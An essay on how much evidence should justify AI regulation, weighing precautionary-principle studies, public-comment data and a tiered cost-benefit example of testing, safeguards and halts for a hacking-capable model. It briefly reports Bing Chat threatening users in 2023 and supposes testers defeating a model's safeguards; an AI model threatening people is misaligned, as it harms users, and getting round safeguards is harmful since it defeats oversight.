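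Bommasani and colleagues' best example of modelling is climate change. From the late 1970s, scientists at what is now ExxonMobil made projections of global warming that later researchers rated between 63% and 83% accurate, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. They also cite the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study, which estimated that unchecked climate change would cost between 5% and 20% of economic output a year, against about 1% for cutting emissions.

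These examples show that models can justify action before most of the harm occurs. But no simulation of AI's effects has a comparable record, so the examples don't show that existing AI forecasts are good enough. Historical comparisons are weaker evidence still, because a writer can choose the history that suits the argument. In the tobacco case, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss at length, companies hid research showing that their product harmed people. That is a strong argument for making AI companies disclose what they know, but it has little bearing on whether to act on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

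Bommasani and colleagues also accept a point from the other side, advising officials to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. The biology trial with 153 novices measured this risk.

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies decide much of what the public learns. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Lawyers also often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Officials who wait for evidence without requiring anyone to produce it may wait a long time.

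There is no evidence of an unprecedented disaster before it happens, and a short safe record proves little about the risk. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They quote statements from 1965, 1990 and 2024 and ask readers to guess which is about AI. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show who is right, because people can express the same doubts whether or not the danger is real.

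Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is a distinction between rules that limit what developers may do with AI, such as bans, and procedural rules about how they do it. Procedural rules include requirements to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect employees who report dangers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt procedural rules, since these produce better evidence.

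One objection is that companies will have to hand over information that later leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That answer is fair, but they are less convincing when they describe the burden as light. A procedural rule can act as a temporary ban, for example if a developer must wait six months for an outside auditor before releasing a model.

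The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others demanded a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt far-reaching policies. Casper and colleagues criticised this demand. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which Casper and colleagues also want.

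### What past mistakes can and cannot show

A record of how often governments have acted too early or too late would help settle the argument. In a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where governments had regulated health or environmental risks that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most from a few publications.

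Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, irradiated food and the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the cases, including acid rain, the danger was real. In another third, scientists had not settled whether it was. In the rest, governments had never regulated, critics had overlooked a different hazard, or a rule had reduced one risk while increasing another.

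The same figures appear in an earlier article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), who concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Scientists rarely prove that something is harmless, and a ban can remove the reason to keep studying it. If half of the roughly 29 unsettled cases proved harmless, and governments had restricted all of those, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 18 or 19.

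The definition also leaves out real but tiny risks that governments regulated at enormous cost. Hansen and Tickner started from published complaints rather than a list of all regulations, so their four cases out of 88 can't show how often regulators raise false alarms.

In the swine flu case, the government responded to an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey by vaccinating more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and some people died from side effects. The false alarm alone doesn't make the decision wrong. Suppose officials face ten threats, each with a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and can prevent each one for $1 billion. If they act every time, they will spend $10 billion to prevent an expected $50 billion of damage, and about nine of their ten precautions will look unnecessary afterwards.

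The evidence about waiting too long has the opposite bias. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos and overfishing. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it. The asbestos case shows that waiting can do harm. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

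But the editors had chosen warnings that came true. Hansen and Tickner report that the editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of unnecessary precautions and found none suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* adds that the authors were told to judge decisions by the spirit of the times and not with hindsight. That makes each study fairer but doesn't correct the selection. If scientists had issued 200 equally credible warnings and only 14 had proved right, a book about those 14 would look the same as if all 200 had proved right.

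Therefore, neither collection can show which mistake governments make more often. Both also mostly cover physical hazards such as chemicals and diseases, so they provide little evidence about software that developers replace every few months.

### What evidence reaches American regulators

Before an American agency writes a rule on AI, it normally asks the public for comments, and companies, universities and campaigners send in evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They left out very short comments and near-duplicates from mass campaigns, then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

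In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

That criticism is only partly fair. A company may describe its own engineering experience without citing anything. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, though these might contain the best data, and counted citations without judging whether a source supported the claim. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited many more legal and government sources than the companies did.

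Much of the research that commenters cited was very new. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Regulators who ignored preprints would miss much of the recent evidence on AI, but those who accepted them would have to check the work themselves.

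Just 38 commenters made 55% of the citations to a commenter's own publications. They included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses.

The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite other research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time an agency referred to comments, it didn't change the binding text. But the study's own results suggest that an agency can't rely on voluntary comments to learn how dangerous a model is. It would have to require companies to test their models and report the results.

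### Matching the measure to the evidence

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course they call "radical optionality". The government would avoid heavy regulation for now but would collect information, test models and hire experts, so that it could regulate competently if a serious danger appeared. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Their case for preparing early is strong because an agency can't recruit specialists and build secure testing facilities in a few weeks.

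They are too relaxed about the expense, though. They argue that the stakes justify almost any public spending on preparation, even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. An official could use that reasoning to defend nearly any project that might help, but a government still has to compare one use of the money with another.

A more precise version of the middle course would require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. Weak evidence would justify testing and reporting, stronger evidence would justify safeguards, and only the strongest would justify a halt. Each measure would expire unless officials renewed it.

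Suppose a company is about to release a model that criminals might use to shut down hospital computers. A large attack would cost $10 billion, including a value for the lives lost. At first, officials know only that earlier models were getting better at hacking. They think there is a 5% chance that this one is good enough for such an attack. If it is, there is a 20% chance that criminals will carry one out within six months. That makes the overall chance of an attack 1% and the expected loss $100 million.

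Safeguards, such as checking users' identities and blocking hacking requests, would cost $100 million over those six months and halve the risk. They would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, so officials shouldn't require them yet. But officials could require a $2 million independent test that correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

The test can show officials when safeguards are worthwhile, although it prevents no attacks itself. There is a 14% chance that the model will fail the test, and if it does, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 5% to 32%. The expected loss is then $643 million, and safeguards would prevent $321 million of it for $100 million, a net gain of $221 million. Multiplying that gain by the 14% chance of failure gives the test an expected value of about $31 million.

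If the model fails, officials should require safeguards but not a halt. Keeping the model off the market for six months would cost $1 billion. It would prevent only 80% of the expected loss, or $514 million, because some criminals would find another tool.

Suppose a second team of testers gets past the safeguards within days and uses the model to shut down exact copies of several hospital networks. No real hospital has been harmed, but officials now estimate a 25% chance of a large attack within six months. The expected loss is $2.5 billion. A halt would prevent $2 billion of it, twice what the halt costs.

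| Evidence | Measure | Cost | Expected benefit | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models were improving at hacking | Independent test and report | $2 million | About $31 million, from better decisions | Two years |
| The model fails one test | Safeguards | $100 million | $321 million | Six months |
| Testers defeat the safeguards and shut down copies of hospital networks | Halt | $1 billion | $2 billion | Six months |

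A halt can be justified on weaker evidence when the potential harm is larger. If the attack would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a halt would be worthwhile as soon as the model failed the first test. It would prevent about $1.9 billion more in expected harm than safeguards would, and would cost $900 million more.

A halt can cost more than the harm it prevents even when the evidence is very strong. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, stopping the first company might prevent only 20% of the harm estimated after the second test, or $500 million, at a cost of $1 billion. Officials would have to restrict both models or neither.

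Expiry dates protect companies from a wrong forecast, but only if officials have to justify each renewal with new evidence. The European Union had to review its ban on virginiamycin, but the ban never ended. If a halt on a model lapsed automatically after six months, the agency would have to run new tests to keep it, and the company could ask to end it sooner by showing that better safeguards worked. But an understaffed agency might miss the deadline, as the Fisheries Service did with the sunflower sea star, and a dangerous model would return to the market.

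A company could also avoid the second and third steps by refusing to cooperate with the tests. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a missing result as a failed one, just as companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger.

The three steps depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the weights before anyone tests them, safeguards and halts come too late, so testing of open models has to happen before publication.
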